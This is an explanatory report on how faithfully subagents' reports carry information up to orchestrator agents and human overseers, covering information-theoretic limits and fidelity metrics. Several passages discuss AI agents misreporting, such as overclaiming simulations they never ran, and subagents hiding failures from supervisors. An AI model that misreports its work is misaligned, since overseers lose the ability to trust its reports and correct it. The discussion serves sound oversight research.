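# The fidelity of reports between agents in hierarchical multi-agent systems

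## Orchestrators, subagents and the reports between them

In a hierarchical multi-agent system, an AI agent called the orchestrator divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. Each subagent does its part and sends back a short written report. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work this way, and OpenAI uses the same arrangement for the "ultra" setting in ChatGPT. By default the orchestrator sees little of the subagents' work beyond their reports, and the person who set the task sees mostly what the orchestrator writes at the end. Anything a report omits or gets wrong therefore stays missing or wrong for everyone above it unless someone checks the work itself.

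### Agents, context windows and records

A language model takes in and produces text, and an agent is a language model that can also act. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". In the loop, the model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a test. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the output to the text the model reads next. The loop ends when the model writes a message that contains no request.

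Everything the model takes into account at one step has to fit in its context window. Developers measure windows in tokens, fragments of text that are on average a little shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the window to working memory and gives a size of one million tokens for the company's current models. Long jobs can exceed even that. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises its own history and continues from the summary. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later.

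The record is the full log of what an agent saw and did, including every tool call, output, edit and message. The report is the short account the agent sends to whoever is above it. A handoff is any point where one agent continues from another's text instead of the record.

### One cycle, from brief to final report

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A company is about to release a new version of its payments service, and a release manager asks an orchestrator whether it is safe to ship. The orchestrator starts five subagents, one each for security, database changes, retry handling, test coverage and performance under load. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) uses a similar code review to explain the orchestrator-subagent pattern, and OpenAI's *Subagents* includes a sample prompt for parallel reviewers of security, test gaps and maintainability.

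The cycle starts with the brief, the instructions and background that the orchestrator sends to a subagent. In Anthropic's agent developer kit, the brief is a single string of text. Unless the subagent starts as a copy of the whole conversation so far, that string is all the orchestrator passes to it, so it must include any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how a vague brief failed in an early version of the company's research system. The brief amounted to "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

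The retry subagent reads the code that handles a slow bank and writes a simulation of it, and by the end it has gone through 150,000 tokens of source files, test output and dead ends. In 3 of its 40 simulated timeouts, the bank's approval arrives after the service has stopped waiting. The service sends the charge again and the customer pays twice. None of the other four subagents finds this defect. The test-coverage subagent correctly finds that all 412 existing tests pass, but no test simulates a late approval.

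When a subagent finishes, Anthropic's kit sends only its final message back to the orchestrator, without the tool calls or their results. Anthropic describes subagents that use tens of thousands of tokens or more and often return 1,000 to 2,000. The documentation of AI SDK, another developer kit, describes a subagent that uses hundreds of thousands and returns perhaps 1,000. Anthropic's kit stores the full record in a separate file, and a developer can resume many subagents with their history intact to ask a follow-up question. But a retry report that omits the double charge gives the orchestrator no reason to go back.

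The orchestrator now merges the five reports, often by summarising them again. This is the only step that combines findings from different subagents. The late approvals expose a missing test, which is relevant to the test-coverage review, but the two subagents never communicate, so the orchestrator has to notice the connection. Anthropic calls the orchestrator an information bottleneck for this reason, and adds that after several such handoffs critical details are often "lost or summarized away".

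After merging, the orchestrator can question the retry subagent, start a sixth subagent, or stop and write its final report to the release manager. That report may cover five reviews in 300 words. The release manager's situation picture, the overall understanding on which a decision rests, comes from that report.

Real systems can have more levels than this, because subagents can start their own subagents. They can also have many more agents. In the "dynamic workflows" in Anthropic's Claude Code, a script runs the subagents and holds their intermediate results, and the model that talks to the user has only the final answer in its context. Users can check what a particular agent found in a progress view, but with hundreds of agents they will presumably check only a few.

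Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) shows how large these systems can be. According to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*, some 950 agents went through 210 million tokens of biological data, narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20, and wrote a report on each of the 20. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* recounts that one agent noticed a row of repeating DNA next to two genes. That observation reached the scientists and made the news. If another agent noticed something equally odd in one of the 3,480 discarded candidates, the 20 reports would not include it.

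### Why the reports are short

Limited space does not fully explain why orchestrators read reports instead of full records. Five records of 150,000 tokens each total 750,000 tokens, which would just about fit in a million-token context window.

Models use a full context window less well than a nearly empty one. Anthropic states that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. *LEAPS* (2026) evaluated 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Two abilities that an orchestrator needs, tracking a changing state and learning patterns from the input, got significantly worse as inputs grew. OpenAI gives the same reason for having Codex subagents return summaries, saying that test logs and stack traces in the main conversation bury the requirements and decisions that the orchestrator is supposed to keep track of. Bigger windows therefore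 let an orchestrator take in more material, but they do much less to keep important information from getting buried.

Rereading every record would also add to the cost. In Anthropic's 2025 data, multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as chats, and the orchestrator would have to process most of that text again. Parallel work is also meant to save time. Five reviews that run at once take only as long as the slowest one, but this is useful only if the orchestrator can take in the results much faster than it could have done the reviews itself.

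### What fidelity means

Fidelity is the extent to which a report lets its reader know and decide what the full record would have. The standard depends on the reader. The retry subagent can leave out 149,000 tokens without losing fidelity if the release manager would have made the same decision after reading them. Four questions cover most of the ways a report can fail.

1. Is what matters there? A retry report that mentions "some timeout edge cases" and leaves out the double charge fails, however well it covers the rest.
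2. Is what is there true? "Retry logic prevents duplicate charges" is false on the subagent's own evidence.
3. Does the wording match the strength of the evidence? The subagent saw the double charge three times, so "may be theoretically possible" is too weak. "The service double-charges on timeout" is too strong, because in 37 runs it did not. The simulation also gives no idea how often real banks answer late, and a good report admits that.
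4. Can the reader trace it to evidence? "Customers can pay twice" is true and alarming. Without the name of the simulation or a line in a log, though, the orchestrator has no easy way to square it with another report in which all 412 tests pass.

An omission is something the reader needed that is in the record but not in the report. A distortion is a statement in the report that the record contradicts or does not support, including one that expresses too much or too little certainty. Distortions are easier to catch because a checker can look for each of the report's claims in the record. To catch an omission, the checker has to go through the record and judge what would matter to the reader, which is close to redoing the subagent's summary.

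Fidelity here means that a report matches the record, not that its findings are true. If the retry subagent's simulation gets the behaviour of banks wrong, a perfectly faithful report will pass on a false finding, and the review will have failed even though the reporting was sound.

Honest loss also differs from misreporting. Compressing 150,000 tokens into 1,000 loses information even if every choice is sensible. Misreporting is a departure from the record that lack of space cannot explain. One form is overclaiming, which means reporting work or success that the agent's own record shows did not happen, such as a subagent writing that it ran 40 simulations when it ran 4. A longer report would reduce honest loss but would not fix overclaiming.

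Information also gets lost on the way down, which can keep a subagent from finding a defect. Suppose the orchestrator has read that this bank sometimes approves late but leaves that out of the brief. The retry subagent may then never simulate a late approval, in which case the defect won't be in its record and even an accurate report of its work can't include it.

Escalation means sending a matter up to a higher level because it needs attention or a decision there. A report can mention a defect without escalating it. If the report lists the double charge as item 9 of 14, between a slow query and an inconsistent variable name, the information is accurate but still quite likely to go no further up the hierarchy. The subagent could have escalated it by stopping at the first double charge and telling the orchestrator immediately.

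### What the person at the top can check

This matters for safety because people who oversee many agents rely on the top report. Someone supervising one agent can follow what it does, but with fifty agents they read what the orchestrator wrote. If a subagent three levels down has done harm or covered up a failure, the supervisor is likely to learn of it only if every report on the way up includes it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, identifies four surfaces on which oversight depends: a model's internal activations, its written reasoning, its external actions and communication between agents. Drawing on 25 expert interviews and the research literature, it concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode.

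People check agents' work poorly even when they can see more than the top-level report. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to verify the work of a web-browsing agent, showing them its steps and summaries of those steps. One participant, who was ordering a pizza with side dishes, believed a log entry that three items were in the cart when there were only two. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and with it they were more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so the effect sizes are rough.

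*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt by OpenAI researchers to help people supervise work that is too long to check. The task was to summarise whole books, which took a labeler over 12 hours on average just to read. The researchers cut each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and so on until one summary remained, usually after three rounds. This reduced an average book from about 120,000 tokens to fewer than 400. Labelers trained the model one step at a time, by writing sample summaries and by picking the better of two outputs. Reading and summarising a whole book took over 50 times as long as one such step. The labelers' instructions asked for coverage, accuracy and doubts marked in square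 brackets, which are much of what fidelity requires.

Wu and colleagues then tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020. Two labelers had read each book in full. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. On average, its summaries scored clearly lower than human-written ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps that produced them, which the researchers attributed to errors accumulating at each level.

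Some of those errors came from a weak model with a window of 2,048 tokens, and current models would avoid many of them. Others arose because the structure gave the model only one passage at a time. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that it was for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which love or resentment builds slowly across a book and each sign is too small to be included in its own chapter's summary. Similarly, five subagents could each see a sign of the same fault in a payments service, with each sign too faint to include in a report.

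The labelers compared each summary only with the text the model had received at that step. Above the bottom level, that text was a set of summaries, so labelers treated a mistake made lower down as fact from there on. Wu and colleagues thought that letting labelers consult the book might have helped, but left this for later because of the short context window and the extra complexity. Their method did keep the whole tree of summaries, so a person who doubted a claim at the top could trace it down to the original passage.

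## The limits on what a short report can carry

Even if every subagent in the payments review is honest, good at its job, and writes the best report it can in the space it has, the orchestrator can end up knowing less than the five records contain. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, sets limits on what a short report can convey, and these limits hold for any model, however capable.

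The crudest limit on a report is its length in tokens. If a vocabulary has V tokens, a message of K tokens can carry at most K × log₂V bits. *StateBridge* (2026), which proposes that agents exchange internal numerical states instead of text, calculates that 64 tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry at most about 1,101 bits. By the same formula, a report of 1,000 tokens can carry at most about 17,200 bits.

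That is far more than the release manager needs. The decision whether to ship is one bit, and "customers can pay twice" takes only a few tokens. The difficulty is picking those tokens out of the subagent's record of 150,000.

### The data processing inequality

Let Y be the fact that matters for the decision, say whether customers will pay twice after the release. Let H be the retry subagent's record and M its report. The mutual information I(Y;H) measures, in bits, how much reading the record reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero if the record has no bearing on Y. If the subagent writes the report from the record alone, the three form a chain, Y → H → M, and the data processing inequality applies:

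I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;H)

However the record is processed, the resulting report cannot contain more information about Y than the record did. Likewise, if the release manager makes a decision A from the report alone, then I(Y;A) ≤ I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;H), so the decision cannot reflect anything about Y that is missing from the report.

The two sides are equal if the report drops only material with no bearing on Y. The inequality assumes that the orchestrator gets information about Y only through the report. If the orchestrator opens the simulation's log or reruns the simulation, the report no longer limits how much information it can get about Y.

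Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this to argue for a single agent. Suppose a multi-agent system reaches some accuracy by working from messages. A single agent that has the full context and uses it perfectly could write the same messages to itself and apply the same rule to them, so it can always match that accuracy. It may also do better by going back to the context.

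To test this, they gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same budget of thinking tokens on questions that take several steps of reasoning. The models were from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families, all now well behind the frontier. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct. A sequential design, in which each agent passes its intermediate results to the next, averaged 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent still did better than the sequential design, but debate and ensemble designs came within a percentage point of the single agent. At 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, most of the multi-agent designs did better than the single agent.

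Some of the sequential design's failures were reporting failures. Tran and Kiela looked at 124 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right as a single agent but wrong in the sequential design. In 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the agents' reasoning but was lost before the final answer. The single agent also lost correct answers this way, but less often, in 9 of the 72 questions that only the sequential design got right.

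None of these agents used tools, which limits how far the result applies to a code review. *PACE* (2026) points out that the argument holds only with a fixed token budget and a single agent that reasons as well over long contexts as over short ones. The argument may not apply to multi-agent designs when a task requires separate contexts, parallel tools or sandboxed execution. The payments review requires at least two of these.

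### What communication costs

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, extend the argument to include tools. They model an agent system as a network in which each agent may see shared material, private material such as a tool's output, and messages from earlier agents. They prove that no such network can make better decisions, on average, than one ideal decision-maker who sees all the shared and private material.

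The theorem still allows a hierarchy to gain from new outside information, such as the retry subagent's simulation. A hierarchy that runs the simulation can easily outperform an orchestrator that doesn't, but it can't outperform an ideal reader who also has the simulation's output. The theorem is more restrictive for roles such as critic or reviewer if the agents in them only reread what the system already has. An orchestrator that rereads the same five reports may reason better about them, but it cannot recover the double charge if all five omit it.

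In Ao and colleagues' experiments, giving the model information it lacked greatly improved its accuracy. A lookup tool raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on questions about invented entities from 24.3% to 82.7%. Access to Wikipedia brought no gain on general-knowledge questions, where the model scored 90.7% without it and 87.2% with it.

They also derive the exact price of deciding from a report instead of the record. Their measure is log loss. A forecaster gives a probability for each possible outcome and pays the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. With base-2 logarithms, a forecaster who gave the true outcome 50% pays 1 bit, and one who gave it 90% pays 0.15. Write V(H) for the lowest average loss anyone can achieve from the record and V(M) for the lowest from the report. Then

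V(M) − V(H) = I(Y;H|M)

The right-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much more someone who has already read the report could learn about Y from the record. When it is zero, the report has perfect fidelity with respect to Y.

Suppose one retry review in five turns up a duplicate charge. When it does, customers go on to pay twice after release 90% of the time, and otherwise 5% of the time. Someone who reads the record knows which forecast to make, and is left with an average uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.323 bits. If the subagent instead writes "some timeout edge cases" whatever it found, its reader can only forecast the overall rate, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%, and is left with 0.760 bits. The vague report therefore loses 0.437 bits, more than half of its reader's remaining uncertainty. A report that adds "in one run the customer paid twice" whenever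 that happened loses none of this information and is only a few words longer.

Ao and colleagues also prove that these losses add up along a chain of handoffs. Even a single handoff cut GPT-4.1 mini's score on the same general-knowledge questions from 90.7% to 41.2%, when one agent read the question and a second had to answer from the first one's message. This was a harsh test, since the sample prompt for the first agent has it analyse the question without answering it. On 50 of the questions, relays of three agents scored higher when they passed a probability for each of the four answers (75.2%) than when they passed prose (58.1%).

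### Exact reports that lose everything

Probabilities are a good format when one agent has seen all the evidence, but they can be useless when several agents each hold a piece of it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example with two agents and an order for a connector. One agent knows which of two equally likely types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type the warehouse delivered. Each correctly reports a 50% chance that the two match, whatever it has seen. Together, the reports give no information about the answer, so the loss I(Y;H|M) is one bit, which is all there was to know. If each agent had named the type it saw, the two reports would have shown whether the types matched.

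The payments review could fail in the same way. One subagent might find how long the service waits for the bank, and another how long the bank can take to answer. If each reports only "moderate timeout risk", the orchestrator can't work out that the bank can take longer to answer than the service waits.

Chu and Shen ran a task of this kind, in which orders and products had to match on connector, capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities by the best available formula gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the underlying specifications gave 60. In a separate task they varied the theoretical loss over nine settings, and the measured penalty for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed within 0.020 nats of it (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Probabilities are enough if the agents' observations are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed, like readings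 from separate sensors on one machine. A formula can then combine the individual estimates into the one that all the observations together would support. Reviewers of different parts of one codebase will often not meet that condition, because many defects lie in how the parts interact.

The other difficulty for an honest sender is not knowing what the reader will need. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent holds a table of yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry matters. If the table has 64 entries, the first agent has to send all 64 bits to be sure of including the right one. If the second agent asks first, 6 bits for the question and 1 for the answer are enough. With 64 tokens for messages, the agents got 100 out of 100 answers right when the second agent asked first, and 74 when the first agent sent entries unasked. Asking first had no advantage when the table was written in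 a code compact enough to fit into one message. Follow-up questions can therefore recover a lot that no fixed report could include, as long as the orchestrator knows what to ask.

### Observers who cannot confer

The five subagents also report without comparing notes first. *The CEO problem* (Berger, Zhang and Viswanathan, 1996) studies the loss of accuracy this causes. In its model, a chief executive wants to follow a sequence of facts that nobody in the firm can observe directly, such as a competitor's tactical decisions. Many agents each observe the sequence with independent errors. The executive is busy, so the agents together may send only R bits per second.

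If the agents can confer, a large enough team can cancel out its members' errors and send a single description. The executive's error can then be as small as anyone likes, provided R exceeds the number of bits per second needed to describe the sequence itself. No finite R achieves this if the agents can't confer, even if there are infinitely many of them, because an agent on its own can't tell its errors from the truth and so uses some of its bits to describe the errors.

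Suppose the competitor makes one yes-or-no choice per second, each equally likely, and every agent sees it correctly 90% of the time. A thousand agents who vote first can send one bit per second and will practically never be wrong. If they cannot vote and must share one bit per second, the simplest scheme is for one agent to send what it saw, which is wrong 10% of the time. With five bits per second, five agents can each send one, and the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. More bits reduce the error but never eliminate it. According to *The Non-Regular CEO Problem* (2014), the error falls exponentially with the total rate R when the facts are discrete, like these choices, but only as 1/R for measurements that follow a bell curve, so halving the error there takes twice the bits.

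The payments subagents look at different parts of a system, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. It does fit the case of five faint signs of the same fault, which might make a clear finding if the subagents pooled them. Talking to each other before they report would help them do that. Berger, Zhang and Viswanathan assume such talk uses no resources, but for agents it takes tokens and time.

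### Why a lossy report can still win

The comparison so far assumes a reader that extracts all the information in its input. Real models don't, and *LEAPS* found that they get worse at tracking a changing state as their inputs grow. The data processing inequality still holds for them, but it compares the report with the whole record, not with the part of the record that the model manages to use.

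Tran and Kiela make this point themselves, and they tested it by damaging the text that Qwen3-30B-A3B worked from. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequential design. At 70%, the sequential design was clearly better. Masking tokens gave a similar but weaker reversal. When they appended irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

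*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects, in both directions. A small Qwen model had to choose its next action and what to apply it to. It was given no help, the full raw context, or a short message from a larger model that had read the context. On ContextBench, a test of finding relevant code, it was right 63.3% of the time without help, 29.4% with the raw context and 77.5% with the message. On ToolSandbox, a test of using software tools, it did better with the raw context (90.3%) than with the message (65.3%). That test covered only 72 steps, and the harm came from the particular sender, since the small model scored 91.7% with messages it wrote itself.

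Xie and colleagues also prove that a message can contain everything the reader needs and still leave it doing little better than guessing, if the wording doesn't suit that reader. In a milder case, Chu and Shen gave a 27-billion-parameter model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compact code, and it got 3 of 25 lookups wrong until they gave it more room to reason. A report therefore has to suit the model that reads it, and none of the formulas above account for this.

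### The handoff tax

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) offers a simple model for comparing the accuracy lost to long contexts with the information lost in handoffs. In the model, a task is a chain of steps, and it succeeds only if every step does. A single agent keeps its whole history, so its context grows with each step. In a relay of fresh agents, each starts from the task statement and a summary by its predecessor, and every handoff incurs a fixed loss, the handoff tax. An agent that compacts its own history incurs the same loss, so the model is about when to summarise, regardless of the number of agents.

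Their illustrative task is to reconcile a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. They measure the risk at each step as the negative natural logarithm of the step's chance of success, so risks along the chain add. For small risks, this is about the chance of failure. They set the risk at 0.002 + 0.000005c, where c is the number of tokens in context, and the handoff tax at 0.02. They chose these values to be plausible and did not measure them.

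At step t the single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens in context, so its risk is 0.007 + 0.002t, which is 0.009 at the first step, 0.051 at the 22nd and 0.207 at the 100th. A fresh agent that does one step has 1,000 + 300 + 400 = 1,700 tokens, for a risk of 0.0105. The tax raises this to 0.0305 at every step after the first. From step 12 the single agent's steps are riskier than the relay's, but its earlier steps were less risky, so its total risk is still lower after 21 steps, at 0.609 against 0.619. After 22 steps the relay's total is lower, at 0.6495 against 0.660.

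The last column of the table shows what happens when each agent does five steps before handing off.

| Transactions | Single agent | New agent every step | New agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 21 | 54.4% | 53.8% | 68.9% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

*Chance of completing the whole ledger without an error, under Anchan and Sen's illustrative values.*

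The crossover at 22 therefore applies only to agents that each take one step, and handing off that often is wasteful. Anchan and Sen show that for long tasks the best number of steps per agent is about the square root of twice the handoff tax divided by the extra risk that each step's tokens add. Here that is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5. If the risk did not grow with context at all, the single agent would do better at every task length, which agrees with the conclusion of Tran and Kiela and of Ao and colleagues. Under the model, a summary should grow until the information saved by the next token is worth no more than the attention it takes up.

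Anchan and Sen then ran a separate experiment with measured values, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. In the relay, a new agent took over every five transactions. Some transactions released or reversed an earlier one and identified it only by a number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in the handoff note. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with over 36,000. From these failure rates and a measured handoff tax of 0.036, they predicted that the relay would overtake the single agent at 10 transactions and do better at 20, 50 and 100.

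The relay beat the single agent at all three lengths, with 100 ledgers at each. It got the final balance exactly right in 64%, 18% and 10% of ledgers, against 49%, 4% and 0% for the single agent. The forecast was for a more lenient measure, which ignores errors in percentage fees, and on that measure the relay's success rate came within 9 percentage points of the prediction at each length. No ledger had fewer than 20 transactions, so the actual crossover point remains untested. The estimate of the tax is also very rough, with a 95% interval from below zero to 0.18.

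The task also made handoffs easier. Releases and reversals never referred to anything more than twelve transactions back, and Anchan and Sen asked for notes with the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions. The outgoing agent therefore had a list of nearly everything its successor could need. No one can write such a list for the retry subagent, because the review is meant to find something nobody expected. The subagent's handoff tax is probably higher, though nobody has measured it.

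Even the curve for one model depends on what counts as failure. In a pilot with up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text, gpt-oss-20b's arithmetic hardly got worse. But at the longest length, about a quarter of its responses left out the answer line that the instructions required, though most of these still contained the right number. A single agent with a long context might similarly get the review right but fail to report it in the way the release manager wanted.

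### Summaries in a simulated rescue

In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation*, Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026) compared a summary with a full history in a task where the situation kept changing. An orchestrator running on Claude Sonnet 5.0 directed drones and ground robots through a simulated city while a fire spread and groups of people moved about. Its prompt contained either the full history of earlier exchanges or a summary of the current state. With the summary, the team rescued 98.1% of the people and used 0.41 million tokens per run, compared with 83.1% and 1.16 million with the full history. Each figure is an average over only five runs.

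Unlike a subagent's report, this summary involves no agent deciding what to leave out. Software rebuilds it from a shared map every time it calls the orchestrator, so a gap in one summary doesn't carry over into the next. The designers still had to choose its contents, and in one run they left out how long ago the robots had last looked at each region. The summary correctly showed that no region remained unobserved, the orchestrator moved its drones to other work, and the team never found the last group of people.

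## How the fidelity of a report is measured

The conditional mutual information I(Y;H|M) would be an ideal measure of what a report loses, but nobody has the probabilities needed to calculate it for a real code review. Researchers use more practical tests instead, and a report can pass one and fail another. They check the report's claims against the record, quiz a reader who has only the report, let another agent continue the work from it, estimate how much information it keeps about its source, or plant defects and count how many are reported to the top of the hierarchy.

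### Checking claims against the record

A checker looks for distortions by splitting the report into claims and searching the record for evidence of each. The report's precision is the share of its claims that the record supports. For example, "The simulation covered 40 timeouts, and no customer paid twice" contains two claims. The retry subagent's record supports only the first, so the precision is 50%.

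The method comes from research on summaries of ordinary text. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists FactCC and FActScore among the method's forerunners. FactCC checks whether a summary is consistent with its source, and FActScore checks a text's atomic facts one by one against a chosen body of knowledge. Other metrics generate questions about a summary, answer them once from the summary and once from the source, and count how often the answers differ. Agents' reports are harder to check because they describe actions as well as facts. A test may have passed, but on an older version of the code or under fewer conditions than the report implies.

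Precision doesn't measure omissions. A report containing only the true claim "The simulation covered 40 timeouts" would score 100%. A writer can also raise precision by adding trivial claims. If two of a report's four claims are false, its precision is 50%, but adding 16 true claims about file names would raise it to 90%.

### Quizzing a reader who has only the report

To find omissions, a tester needs a list of facts that the report should contain. A reader who sees only the report answers a question about each fact, and the share of correct answers is the report's recall. The possible answers should include "not stated in the report", because otherwise the reader has to guess about omitted facts and will sometimes guess correctly.

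In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) generated each handoff note from twelve invented facts, such as who owns a task and when it is due. A strong model read only the note and answered twelve questions, and a program compared its answers with the original facts. Because the facts were invented, the model couldn't answer from general knowledge.

Zeng also tried searching the notes for each fact's original wording. After six handoffs between strong models, the search undercounted the surviving facts by 8.3 points in one compact format because the notes had reworded them. When a weak model passed the notes on, the search overcounted by 3 to 5 points in three of the five formats, probably because the notes kept the right names and numbers but attached them to the wrong things. A false sentence in a payments report could likewise contain "3", "40" and "charged twice".

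For real work, somebody has to extract the list of facts from the record, and mistakes in the list make the scores wrong. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) cites an audit of LoCoMo, a common test of conversational memory, that found errors in 6.4% of the answer key. Spencer avoids this by inventing the facts before any text exists. A program scripts the life of a fictional user and gives each fact the dates between which it holds. A model writes chats and emails containing those facts, a checker looks for each fact in the text, and the questions come from the script. Finally, a model that can read all the text tries to answer the questions. It answered 215 of the 220 correctly, and Spencer dropped the other five.

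Spencer tested the notes that an assistant keeps about its user. The later reader of these notes is in a similar position to an agent receiving a report, because it has only the notes. In 66 audits, a model marked each fact as correct, distorted or absent in the notes. The more careful of two note-writing methods recorded 84.5% of the facts correctly, and the other recorded 74.6%. The assistant answered 1.6% of questions wrong when the notes had the relevant fact right, and 24.2% when the fact was distorted or absent. The same model audited the notes and graded the answers, which may exaggerate this difference.

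The length of the test also affected which notes scored best. With three weeks of history, notes of a fixed maximum size scored 81.2% and a growing graph of facts scored 75.9%. With nine weeks, the fixed-size notes scored 78.4% and the graph scored 90.4%, because the fixed-size notes had dropped old material. A test on short subagent runs could similarly favour a reporting format that fails on long ones.

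A quiz score also depends on which questions the report's writer expects. A subagent that knows it will have to report test counts will include them, so a quiz about those counts will show very little about what else it omitted. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) therefore scores compacted text separately on questions the writer knows in advance and questions hidden from it.

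Another problem is how to score a fact that is nearly right. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) addresses this for requirements that can be written as logical conditions. It pairs the requirements in a handoff with the original ones and gives each pair a penalty equal to the share of cases in which the two disagree. Each missing or extra requirement adds a penalty of half a point. If the number of retries can range from 0 to 9, the penalty for writing "at most 4" instead of "at most 5" would be a tenth of a point.

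### High scores without the fact that matters

Suppose a tester lists 20 facts from the retry subagent's record. The report gets 12 of them right, gets 2 wrong, omits 6 and makes no other claims. Its recall is 12/20, or 60%, and its precision is 12/14, or 86%. If a reader of the report had to answer a yes-or-no question about each fact and guess at the 6 omitted ones, about 3 of the guesses would be right by luck, and recall would appear to be 75%.

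Neither score depends on which six facts are missing. If the double charge is one of them, the release manager ships a service that can charge customers twice. A report that included the double charge and instead omitted the name of a configuration file would have the same scores. A report with 95% recall can still omit the one fact that should stop the release.

A better score would weight each fact by its effect on the decision. To find the weights, a tester can give a decision-maker the report with and without a fact and record how much the probability of shipping changes. Suppose the double charge changes it by 0.80 and each of the other 19 facts by 0.01, for a total of 0.99. A report with only 12 of the minor facts then has a weighted recall of 0.12/0.99, or 12%. Replacing one of them with the double charge raises weighted recall to 0.91/0.99, or 92%, while ordinary recall stays at 60%.

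Adding up the weights assumes that each fact matters separately, but one fact often changes how much another matters. For example, "All 412 tests pass" stops being reassuring when the reader learns that no test simulates a late approval. A tester would have to add and remove such facts together, and also count the harm done by false claims against the report. Twenty facts have too many combinations to try, so the tester would need to pick the likely ones.

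Experiments on financial summaries support weighting by effect. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two models judged whether company filings and earnings calls were good or bad news for investors, first from the full text and then from a summary about 4% as long. When GPT-5.4 mini summarized the filings, the judgement changed in 31.5% of cases. Some of that was noise, since rereading the full filing also changed the judgement in 7.0% of cases.

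Lee and colleagues then took summaries that had changed the judgement and put back some of the omitted facts, all of which ordinary recall would count equally. For filings, adding back caveats, comparisons and other context restored the original judgement in 37% of these cases, while adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts restored it in 16–19%. For earnings calls the gap was smaller, at 33% against 19–27%.

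### Continuing from the record or from the report

A report can also be judged by how well another agent can continue a task from it. The tester stops an agent partway through a task and has a second agent continue from that point twice, once using the record and once using the report. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in success or effort comes from the report, apart from random variation between runs.

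KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, did this with 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests for the solution. They interrupted an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result and, if a test had failed, after its next edit. This gave 181 handoff points. At each one they froze the files and gave a successor one of four views of the earlier work:

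- the files alone
- the files and the full record up to that point
- the files and a summary in free prose
- the files and structured notes, with fixed fields for such things as changed files, test evidence, remaining uncertainty and the recommended next step

KC and Budathoki did 2,172 runs across three successor models. They measured whether the final code passed the official tests and how many agent events (actions or tool outputs) the successor needed.

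| Successor | Files alone | With full record | With summary | With structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 events | 51.4%, 53 events | 50.8%, 55 events |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 39 events |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 events | 43.6%, 123 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

*Share of tasks solved and median number of agent events in KC and Budathoki's experiment.*

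Compared with the files alone, the other three views cut the median number of events by 20–59% and the number of prompt tokens by 42–63%. The gains in solved tasks were smaller and less consistent. The full record raised the solved rate by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points, which was statistically significant for every successor. The summary and the structured notes raised it significantly only for Devstral.

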